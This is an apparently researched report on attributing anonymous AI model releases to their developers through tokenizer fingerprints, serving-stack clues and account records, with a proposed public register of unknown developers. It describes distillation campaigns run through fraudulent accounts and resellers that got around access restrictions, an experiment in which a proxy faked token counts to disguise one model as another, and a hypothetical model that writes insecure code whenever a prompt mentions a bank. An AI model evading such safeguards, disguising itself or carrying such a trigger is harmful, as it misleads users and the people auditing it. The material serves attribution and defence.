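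On 26 August Zhipu released Ox Alpha's weights under the name GLM-5.3-Flash, which TechNode reported as confirmation that the model was part of the GLM series. The analysts who suspected Zhipu were right about the company, but Ox Alpha was not GLM-5.3 itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), Ox Alpha had 320 billion parameters and a different architecture from Zhipu's earlier models. GLM-5.3 had 743 billion parameters.

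unclecode had warned about this kind of mistake in modelprint's documentation: "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." A company can run two different models on the same serving stack, as Zhipu did.

### How much four matches are worth

Four matching token counts all come from one tokenizer, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

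Suppose ten labs are equally likely to have made a model. A token count matches lab A's, and this match is 20 times more likely if A made the model than if any other lab did. Bayes' rule multiplies each lab's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that lab made the model. Lab A has a weight of 20 and the other nine labs 1 each, so the probability that A made the model is 20/29, or 69%.

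If four such matches were independent, the analyst could raise 20 to the fourth power to get 160,000. The probability that lab A developed the model would then be 160,000/160,009, or 99.99%.

But a lab with the same tokenizer as A would match on all four strings. If only A's tokenizer could match the first string, the other three matches would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 69%. In practice, a different tokenizer can match one string by chance, so later matches add some evidence. The analyst has to estimate how much more likely each new match is if lab A built the model, given the matches already found. If each of the last three is only twice as likely, the combined factor is 160.

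| How the analyst treats the four matches | Combined factor | Probability for lab A |
|---|---|---|
| As one piece of evidence | 20 | 69% |
| As partly dependent | 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 | 95% |
| As independent | 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 | 99.99% |

Testing more strings makes a coincidental match less likely, but it can't distinguish between two companies that use the same tokenizer, because both would match on every string. MiMo matched Ox Alpha on 18 of Turner's 50 strings, or 36%. If an unrelated tokenizer had a 36% chance of matching each string independently, it would match all 50 about once in 10²² attempts. Even if the strings aren't fully independent, coincidence is a very poor explanation for 50 matches.

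### Adding "none of these"

The calculation so far also assumes that one of the ten labs made the model. Suppose the analyst instead gives a 20% chance that an unlisted developer made it, which leaves 8% for each lab. Lab A publishes its weights, and the analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that an unlisted developer would have built on them and kept the tokenizer.

As more token counts match, the analyst can rule out everyone with a different tokenizer. That leaves lab A, which started at 8%, and an unlisted developer using A's weights, which started at 5% (a quarter of 20%). Lab A's probability is then 8/13, or 62%. Further token counts can't raise it, because they would be the same in either case.

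The analyst needs a different kind of evidence to distinguish lab A from a company that built on its model weights. If the error messages also match lab A's, and such a match is five times as likely for A as for the other company, A's weight in the calculation rises from 8 to 40 and its probability becomes 40/45, or 89%. At this point, one match from the serving stack helps more than another hundred token counts. Ox Alpha's error messages were useful for the same reason, though they would have been less useful if Zhipu often hosted other companies' models.

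### Shared bases

Many developers build on another company's weights. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, created its Tenet model by training Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 further on legal tasks. Harvey disclosed the base model, but if it had released Tenet anonymously, the token counts would probably have pointed to Moonshot, which trained only the base model.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's relationship to the one it was built from remains visible after further training. They studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights. For each Nemotron model, they calculated what share of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. VAIL's method compares models' behaviour, using scores that ordinary APIs don't usually provide, while Cisco's compares their weights.

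| Weights the Nemotron models started from | Qwen share by behaviour | Qwen share by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia's own | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

Both methods detected the Qwen ancestry, even though Nvidia had published all of these models. A fingerprint can therefore lead to the company that trained the base model instead of the one that released the final model. Chang and colleagues warn that similarity doesn't prove descent, because two models may have learned from the same data or the same teacher.

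For example, the models built from Nvidia's own weights were no closer to Qwen in their weights than the catalogue average, but they were closer than average in their behaviour. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain the difference. However, the two catalogues contain different models, and Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Bruckner found similar cases. The software company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers were only 0.141 away from those of an open-weight Qwen model, about the usual distance between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result, not an accusation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-2.6-1T were also grouped with the Qwen models. Relatives of both had appeared anonymously earlier in 2026, as Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha, and an analyst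 who identified developers by the nearest model family might have attributed them to Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

Further training can also hide a model's ancestry. One of the Nemotron models that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

### Distillation and borrowed architecture

A developer can distill an older model by training a new one on its outputs, sometimes obtained through false accounts. The new model may then resemble the older one without sharing its tokenizer, because the developer can tokenize the copied text in its own way. If two models write alike but their token counts for the same text differ, distillation or shared training data is more plausible than a shared base model. Matching token counts don't rule out distillation, since a developer may use both the tokenizer and the outputs of another company's model.

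Companies also borrow published designs. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes how Zhipu combined several of them. Thirty-four of the model's layers use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, a method for processing long prompts efficiently. Another 11 use attention methods from DeepSeek, and the system that carries information between layers is also based on DeepSeek's work.

An analyst who had seen only this architecture might have suspected Moonshot or DeepSeek. It also differed from the architecture of Zhipu's previous models. Ruling out Zhipu for that reason would have been a mistake, although an architectural mismatch had correctly counted against DeepSeek in the case of Hunter Alpha.

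Two developers can use the same architecture, train their models separately, and end up with completely different weights. If the weights are available, comparing them therefore gives much better evidence of common ancestry than comparing architectures.

### Linking two releases without knowing the developer

An analyst can compare two anonymous models without suspecting any particular company. In February 2026, davedean published Pony Alpha's token counts for 17 strings. Someone who had never heard of Zhipu could have sent the same strings to Ox Alpha in August and compared the counts. If both models are online at once, as Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha were, the analyst can apply Xi's test of constant differences directly to the pair.

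This works only if somebody records the first model's behaviour before the model disappears. Raw token counts are more useful than a conclusion such as "resembles GLM", because later analysts can compare them with models that didn't exist at the time. A few mismatched counts wouldn't necessarily rule out a link, since a developer may revise its tokenizer between releases, as Zhipu apparently did between GLM-4 and GLM-5.

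Bruckner's distances can also be calculated without developer names, but they aren't enough on their own, because a model's nearest neighbour in his results belonged to a different family about 40% of the time. A small distance is a reason to examine a pair of models more closely, for example by checking for matching token counts, video handling or error messages.

Evidence from the serving stack needs a control when both models are on the same platform, because some platforms rewrite error messages and set their own limits. The analyst can send the same faulty request to models on that platform from several unrelated, known developers. If these models all return the same message as the anonymous ones, the message comes from the platform and doesn't help link the two anonymous models.

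If only the tokenizer matches, the safest conclusion is that the models share a tokenizer. Xi's protocol allows "cannot attribute" as a result, so an analyst can record the match without naming a developer.

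## How AI companies trace groups through their accounts

A company that sells access to its own model can see its users' accounts, payments and network addresses, and often their prompts. AI companies already use such records to group cases of misuse by the actor behind them. In 2026, some also accused rival developers of using fake accounts to distill their models.

### What a GTG label covers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives numbered labels to the actors it finds misusing the model. The labels begin with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic (2025) used GTG-2002 in August 2025 for a cybercriminal operation. Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) used GTG-1002 for a group that the company attributed to the Chinese state. The labels had five digits by September 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting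 and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That report refers back to a GTG-10002, which is presumably GTG-1002 renumbered.

The new numbers may be less neutral than they look, since the first digit seems to indicate a country and the second a type of misuse. Labels beginning with 16 belong to Chinese companies accused of distillation, those beginning with 17 to Chinese weapons work, and those beginning with 27 to Russian weapons work. Anthropic doesn't explain the system, and GTG-04001, a Russian propaganda operation, doesn't fit the pattern.

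The labels also cover very different things:

| Label | Who it covers | What connects the activity |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-54006 | One person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts | A single operator and a custom program |
| GTG-24015 | Four accounts producing content for Russian state media | The same kind of work for state outlets |
| GTG-34001 | Three accounts, each tied to a different Iranian propaganda institution | A shared state doctrine |
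| GTG-50014 | Several clusters of criminals with their own tools | Similar methods and aims, and suspected links to ShinyHunters |

The label GTG-54006 refers to a single actor. GTG-34001 is closer to a label for a shared sponsor, since Anthropic describes three operations at three institutions and gives no evidence that one team ran them all. Under Unit 42's rules, the three operations would probably have remained separate clusters. Anthropic hasn't published comparable rules for creating or merging labels. Its *Threat Intelligence* page says only that investigators work out who is responsible "where the evidence allows".

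GTG labels rarely correspond exactly to the names security firms give groups. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, is "consistent with public reporting" linking it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, but it doesn't say the two are the same. Analysts can compare them because Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi two months earlier. Malpedia lists 37 GTG labels as separate tags on the September report, but GTG-20006 isn't one of them.

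Account records can reveal more about people than malware does. The Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. In another case, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Such details may become more important for clustering as AI makes other clues less reliable. GTG-20006, for example, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a list of file hashes would soon be out of date.

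### Google and OpenAI

Google tracks groups that misuse its AI model under the same labels it already uses for intruders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how UNC6418, an unattributed actor, used the Gemini model to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Google then saw the same actor send phishing emails to those accounts. It could use one label for both the preparation and the attack because it runs an AI model and also investigates intrusions. Anthropic, by contrast, loses sight of many operations once they leave its platform.

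OpenAI has both borrowed names and coined its own. In February 2024 it used Microsoft's names for five state-linked groups, including Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28. In May it coined the name "Bad Grammar" for a previously unreported Russian influence operation.

Companies also share leads with each other, which helps when an actor moves from one company's model to another's. Anthropic found GTG-54004, a Kenyan political campaign, after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

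### The accusations of February 2026

The closest precedent for tracking AI developers began on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the developers had got around this through resellers, which use their own accounts to pass customers' requests to Claude.

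Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It cited matching IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, which is information attached to a request other than its text. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The evidence it described for each developer differed:

| Developer | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to each other | What linked them to the developer |
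|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | Metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | No specific signal given | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No specific signal given | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

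The most detailed evidence that accounts belonged together concerns DeepSeek, which was responsible for only about 1% of the exchanges. For all three companies, Anthropic described a general pattern in which hundreds of accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This suggests common control, although ordinary customers also switch quickly to a better model.

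TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had responded publicly by the time its article appeared.

### Later accusations and the replies

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign then known. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, again with high confidence, and given totals for five of them. These totals cover periods of such different lengths that daily averages are easier to compare.

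| Developer | Label | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | GTG-16005 | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | GTG-16002 | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | GTG-16001 | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | GTG-16006 | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | GTG-16008 | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

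The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic published each of these labels with the name of a company, so they don't work like Mandiant's UNC numbers. Anthropic may have used them internally before it knew who was responsible, but it doesn't mention this in its reports.

An early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro first appeared anonymously as Hunter Alpha. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered free access to MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect developers' conversations and replay them through Claude. Most of the replaying began as the free trial was ending. That timing fits the theory, but Xiaomi could also have run an ordinary promotion and only later decided to use the data.

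Other organisations made similar accusations. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their actions. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to copy Gemini's reasoning, but didn't name anyone. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

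China's commerce ministry rejected the US agencies' advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of a double standard. These objections mostly concern whether distillation is wrong, and don't address the evidence about who controlled the accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

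### From an account to a company

Shared payment details are good evidence that two accounts have the same owner, but the owner may be a reseller with many customers. In February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Clustering this activity by account would have put all three companies in one group. Investigators have to sort the individual requests instead, for example by repeated wording. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic in shared accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much its totals depend on its method.

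Metadata that matches a developer's employees is stronger evidence of who sent the requests. Somebody could impersonate an employee, but would have little reason to, because only Anthropic was likely to see the records. An employee might also use Claude without the employer's knowledge. This is implausible for a campaign with millions of exchanges and thousands of accounts, but more plausible for the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February.

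Account records can also point to the wrong person. One activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer), so the activity would at first have seemed to come from the keys' owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and keep replacing them, which makes each account less informative.

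Even a correct link between an account and a company doesn't show what the company was doing. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was building a drone swarm, but eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Similarly, some of the traffic attributed to Moonshot came from its customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It also says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, which is a separate claim that the number of exchanges can't prove.

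The content of an account's requests can sometimes help an AI company trace the group behind it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and searching only for suspicious accounts would have missed those purchases.

The US agencies cautiously claim more about the Chinese government than any of this evidence shows. Even if they are right, the government's awareness alone doesn't make it a sponsor.

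### What an outsider could check

As with security firms' telemetry, only the company that holds the account records can check most of these findings. The AI cases are even harder to judge because the accuser and the accused sell competing products. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it used the February accusations to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Semafor argued that Anthropic's disclosure of GTG-1002 also worked as marketing, and Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google's report presents the company as both victim and hero. But Anthropic's report of 151 million exchanges with a single rival is also an admission that its defences had repeatedly failed.

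Outsiders can at least check whether the published numbers are consistent. Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June count fell within the overlap, about 122 million would remain for the 56 days after that, or 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier average of 640,000 but below the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day. Both counts could be right if the campaign grew quickly, or Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, because Anthropic counted more than 25,000 accounts in June but in September described one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size.

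Anyone who saved Kimi's replies from that period could test the claim that Moonshot's customers had received Claude's answers. They could compare the replies with known samples from both models, using the fingerprinting methods that detect dishonest resellers. DeepSeek's replies would be harder to test, because Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests only from selected users of certain programming tools. A few questions sent in the usual way might all have gone to DeepSeek's own model.

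Tests of a finished model can show that it resembles Claude, but not who collected the training data or whether they used false accounts. Records from another company are more useful for those questions. OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot is some corroboration if OpenAI relied on its own logs, though OpenAI is a competitor and already knew Anthropic's conclusions. Five of the six companies in the government advisory are also on Anthropic's list, but this overlap is harder to weigh because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so some of the evidence may be the same.

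A company could make its claims easier to check without publishing customers' data. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic had published a hash of a dated prediction then, as Xi recommends for anonymous models, outsiders could later have compared the prediction with the release. A company could also let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the accounts in confidence, including some it had decided not to attribute to anyone.

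## Keeping a register of unknown developers

The people who tested Pony Alpha in February 2026 and Ox Alpha in August published their results in blog posts, on X and in code repositories. A public register could collect such results. Its keepers would list each anonymous release, group the releases that seem to share a developer, and preserve the evidence after the models go offline.

Nobody seems to keep a register like this. The nearest thing is Xi's collection of 20 releases, which comes with archived specifications and a blank worksheet for other auditors. But Xi tries to match each release separately with a known model, so the collection has no entry for an unidentified developer behind several releases. *What Are Stealth Models?*, a blog post by the software company GitKraken, counts 19 anonymous models on OpenRouter, eight of them never identified. That count is unreliable, because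 the post matches 12 of the 19 with known models, which leaves seven unidentified rather than eight, and it doesn't mention Quasar Alpha.

Other registries cover developers who identify themselves. *AI model registries*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes China's registry, in which companies must file their generative AI algorithms, and an EU database of high-risk AI systems. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) would require developers of large models to describe them confidentially to a registry, and would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model. Developers could still preview models anonymously under that proposal, because the registry's entries needn't be public. But developers who ignored the law, whom an analyst would most want to track, would be missing from the registry.

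A register of unknown developers could borrow most of its rules from security firms, although they are untested for this purpose.

### Five units to keep apart

| Unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | One model on offer at one place from a certain date | Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter from 11 March 2026 |
| Model family | Models with a common ancestor or tokenizer | Zhipu's GLM-5 models |
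| Developer cluster | Releases that seem to share one unidentified developer | Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha, before Xiaomi claimed them |
| Organisation | A company, laboratory or person with a name | Xiaomi |
| Sponsor | Whoever directs or pays the developer | A government that funds a laboratory |

Keeping these fields separate takes more work and leaves many of them empty, especially the sponsor field. But an analyst who treats a model family as a developer will attribute every model built on Moonshot's weights to Moonshot. An empty sponsor field is also useful, because it shows readers that nobody has established who is paying.

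A preview and the finished product also need separate entries. Willison recalls that the version of Llama 4 that topped a blind-comparison ranking was not the one the public later received. The register should therefore describe Hunter Alpha as an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro, not as the same model.

The register also needs a field for each release's supplier. Under OpenRouter's terms, the supplier of an anonymous model has either developed it or obtained a licence for it, so even OpenRouter may not be dealing with the developer.

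### Opening a record and forming a cluster

Unit 42 usually wants two related events before it creates a cluster. For AI models, one release should be enough to open a record, because the model may be gone before its developer releases another. But people upload so many open-weight models under pseudonyms that this rule would fill the register with hobby projects, so for those the keepers could also require wide use, unusually strong performance or a report of harm. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and will miss models that become important later.

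Grouping releases needs a stricter rule. Twenty releases form 190 pairs. If 170 of these pairs contain models from different developers, a fingerprint test with Bruckner's error rate of 7.3% would produce about 12 false links. A second, independent test that wrongly accepts one pair in ten would reduce the number of false links to about one.

A developer cluster should require at least two releases and two kinds of evidence that don't depend on each other, such as token counts and error messages. At least one feature the releases share should be rare, and the analyst should write down who else could have produced it. This rule will sometimes split one developer's releases into separate clusters, for example when the developer moves to a new serving stack between releases. That seems better than wrongly combining two developers, because analysts can merge the records later.

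It makes more sense to repeat the tests on another day and have a second analyst reproduce the comparison than to set a fixed waiting period, which would add little.

### Labels, relations and confidence

Each cluster could get a serial number such as UAD-0007, for "unknown AI developer". The prefix "DEV" could be confused with the one Microsoft used for hackers until 2023. The usual argument for descriptive names is that people forget numbers, but this matters less here because most releases already have a memorable code name. A descriptive name would also tempt the register's keepers to include a guess about the developer's country or identity. After somebody identifies the developer, the keepers should add the organisation's name and the date but keep the number, so that readers can still follow old reports.

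The four relations between attackers' names (same as, part of, overlaps with, formerly) work for developer clusters too. Models need a few others, such as "built from", "trained on the outputs of" and "uploaded by". "Not the same as" would also be useful, since a newsletter was still treating Hunter Alpha as DeepSeek's five months after Xiaomi claimed it. Many relations would be hard to use consistently, so the keepers should add a new one only when a real case requires it.

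The register should have separate confidence ratings for the link between two releases and for the identity of their developer. Google's ratings of "confirmed", "suspected" and "possible" would work for both. Xi also grades how specific an identification is: the model family, the version line, the variant (such as a smaller, faster edition) or the exact set of weights.

Xi's record for Big Pickle, a model that has been anonymous on the OpenCode service since November 2025, is a good example of an unfinished entry. On 24 August 2026, Xi stored a prediction, with low to medium confidence, that the model belonged to the GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 family. Xi also recorded that the analysis could go no further because OpenCode didn't supply usable token counts. Anyone can score the prediction if a developer claims Big Pickle, and even if none does, later analysts can see which candidates Xi excluded and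 why.

Xi concluded "cannot attribute" for Aurora Alpha because too many models had the same context window. Xi made a tentative guess for Owl Alpha and reports that it was later confirmed as LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan.

A developer's claim also needs checking, because somebody could falsely claim a popular model. After Zhipu claimed Ox Alpha, Xi sent four of the old Ox Alpha prompts to the newly public model, both on OpenRouter and through Zhipu's API. Each time, the model used exactly 75 fewer tokens than Ox Alpha had. The register's keepers could require a test like this, or the platform's agreement, before marking a claim as confirmed.

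Every merger or split should have a dated entry with the reasons, the evidence against it and the names of the analysts who approved it. The keepers should also list any warnings that relied on a merger, so they can correct those warnings if the merger turns out to be wrong.

### An invented record

In a hypothetical example, two pseudonymous accounts upload open-weight models, which the register lists as REL-0112 and REL-0131. A third upload, REL-0158, then undermines the link between the first two.

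| Date | What happens | What the keepers record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | REL-0112 appears. Testers find that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a bank. | New release, developer unknown |
| 19 May | REL-0131 appears from another account. Both tokenizers contain the same 212 extra tokens, which no other model in a catalogue of 3,000 has. | Possible link |
| 2 June | A second analyst repeats the comparison and finds the same odd folder path in both models' settings files. | Suspected link, cluster UAD-0007 |
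| 4 June | The keepers advise users of REL-0131 to test it for the banking fault. | Warning, based on UAD-0007 |
| 2 September | REL-0158 appears from a third account, with the same tokens and folder path. Its notes credit a training kit that has circulated on a private forum since January. | Link under review |
| 9 September | An analyst obtains the kit and finds both the tokens and the path in it. | UAD-0007 withdrawn, three separate releases |
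| 10 September | Testers find no banking fault in REL-0131. | Warning corrected |

The June decision followed the rules, since the link was supported by two releases and two kinds of evidence, one of them very rare. But the tokens and the folder path had both come from the kit, so they only looked independent.

The rarity score would not have revealed the mistake. In June the extra tokens scored ln(3,000/2), or 7.3. With a third model on file they scored ln(3,000/3), or 6.9, which is still high, even though they were now almost worthless as evidence of a common developer. The case for the link failed because the analysts now had a good answer to who else could have used those tokens.

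The three models could still have the same developer even after the withdrawal, since one person could have used the kit three times, or written it. The keepers should record that the releases share a training kit, list the developers as unknown and avoid entering "not the same as". They should also keep the number UAD-0007 on file with an explanation, since somebody may come across the June warning years later.

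### A six-month wait may bring nothing new

Unit 42 watches a cluster for at least six months before treating it as one actor. This works less well for AI developers because they release so few models. Xi's 20 releases came from nine developers, an average of about two each.

Zhipu released Pony Alpha on 6 February 2026 and Ox Alpha on 20 August, 195 days later. If neither had been claimed, a six-month observation period starting with Pony Alpha would have ended two weeks before the second release. Xiaomi, by contrast, released Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha on the same day and has no other known preview in 2026, so waiting for more releases would have added nothing.

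Unit 42 makes an exception when it has an unusually large amount of good data. That exception should not extend to an anonymous model, even though an analyst can question it thousands of times. The answers describe that model very well, but they provide little information about which features its developer will keep in the next one. A cluster of two releases should therefore stay at "suspected" until there is a third release or the platform confirms the link.

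The register's maintainers could at least test every model promptly. Xi estimates that a full audit takes about 100 requests and 10,000 tokens, which would cost a few cents at Ox Alpha's later list price.

### Weights can be copied, but a service can vanish

The private telemetry that divides security firms is largely not a problem with open-weight models, because anyone who doubts a link between two models can download both and repeat the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes new methods for determining whether one model was fine-tuned (trained further) from another, even if the original developer left no watermark in the weights.

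The same report says that people also distribute open-weight models through dark-web forums. The keepers should store a hash of each file so that they can recognise an exact copy elsewhere. They may also want to keep the weights in case the hosting site deletes them, but keeping a stolen model could be illegal, and keeping a dangerous one could be unwise.

A model behind an API is much easier to lose. OpenRouter's terms allow it to remove an anonymous model at any time without notice. The register's keepers would have to save the listing and record the token counts, error messages and limits as soon as the model appeared. Because the same terms restrict testing and publication, they should first get the platform's permission, or at least legal advice.

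Evidence from an API can also be false. In one of Xi's experiments, a program passed requests to Moonshot's Kimi but altered the reported token counts to match Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and the tokenizer test identified the model as GLM. Xi caught the deception only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked, and a more careful operator would presumably have hidden that too. In another experiment, Xi swapped the model behind an unchanged name and detected the switch by repeating the token counts. The register should record an API release as a series of dated measurements, since the same code name may not always refer to the same model.

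### Asking the platform

Unlike intruders, the developers of anonymous previews often register with a company that knows their names. According to Roo Code, OpenAI offered OpenRouter the trial of its unreleased model in 2025, so OpenRouter already knew who the developer was, while an analyst could have spent weeks inferring it.

A platform could disclose who supplied a model without spoiling its launch. It could deposit the supplier's name with a trusted body, which would release it after a fixed period or if the model caused serious harm. It could also confirm only whether the same supplier had provided two releases, which would show whether they belong in the same developer cluster without identifying the supplier.

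Platforms might refuse to adopt a disclosure rule, because a supplier who disliked it could go to another site. Regulators might have more success. The Next Web reports that transparency obligations under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, with penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. It says the law depends on knowing which provider is responsible.

The register should rely on disclosure instead of inference wherever disclosure is available. Some inference will still be necessary, because a supplier may only be licensing the model from someone else, and a site that hosts uploaded weights may have only the uploader's email address.

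### Who should keep it

A company could start a register quickly. OpenRouter already has the developers' names, but it has promised to keep some of them confidential. AI developers such as Anthropic have account records that nobody else can see, but they would be labelling their own competitors. A security firm has the right skills and fewer conflicts of interest, though it gains publicity from a striking attribution.

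A public institute would be better placed to hold confidential names, and a law could require platforms to supply them. But developers might distrust it for political reasons. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Chinese developers would probably see a register run by the US government as another example of this, and American developers would be unlikely to trust a Chinese one.

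A consortium of universities, platforms and testing groups would be harder to dismiss as one country's or company's project, and its members could check each other's comparisons. But it would be slow, and members might try to block entries about themselves.

It would probably be best to divide the work between a consortium and a public body. The consortium could publish the releases, measurements and clusters. The public body could hold the suppliers' names and answer limited questions about them, so that the consortium's members would have no secret names to leak.

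### What a label permits before anyone has a name

Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) describes a problem that a register could have reduced. In the six days before Zhipu claimed Ox Alpha, people registered 80 domains containing the model's name. One of them, a chat site with no apparent link to the developer, became Google's first result for the model. The site invited users to paste in an entire codebase, and its operator could read whatever they entered. Zhipu couldn't ask for the site's removal without revealing that it was the developer.

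The register's keepers could have written an entry that listed OpenRouter and OpenCode as the known ways to reach Ox Alpha, and warned people about other sites, without knowing who had developed the model.

A company can also base precautions on a label. Netcraft advises treating a model from an unknown developer like any other software of unknown origin, by testing it under controlled conditions and keeping the company's code away from it. If one release in a cluster turned out to leak data, the company could block the others until somebody had tested them. This could matter to many people, since Ox Alpha processed more than 5 trillion tokens on its busiest day.

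The file also becomes more useful as it grows. OpenRouter listed another anonymous model, Crouton Alpha, on 3 November 2026. An analyst who had stored measurements of earlier releases could have compared it with all of them that day, including those no longer online.

### What still needs a name

The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added ten companies connected with Zhipu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributes the decision to their contribution to China's military modernisation through AI research. All exports to them now require a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*.

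A label such as UAD-0007 would be useless for this, because an exporter has to check a customer against a list of legal names. "Zhipu" alone wouldn't be precise enough. The rule in the Federal Register lists six companies in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The government needs to be sure of these names because a mistake is hard to reverse. The committee in charge can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one (Federal Register, 2025).

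The list applied to Zhipu throughout Ox Alpha's anonymous preview. But as SiliconANGLE pointed out at the time, users couldn't check who was receiving their code. If any of that code was subject to export controls, an American user might have broken the rules without knowing it.

Other restrictions have the same limitation. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. An agency can't apply that order to an anonymous model unless it knows where the developer is based, though it could ban anonymous models altogether. Washington has also restricted Chinese developers' access to overseas data centres, which a data centre can enforce only if it knows who its customer is. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that this restriction and stronger defences against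 distillation were delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. To defend against distillation, OpenAI or Anthropic can block a cluster of suspicious accounts without knowing who owns them.

Naming a developer doesn't always lead to restrictions either. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

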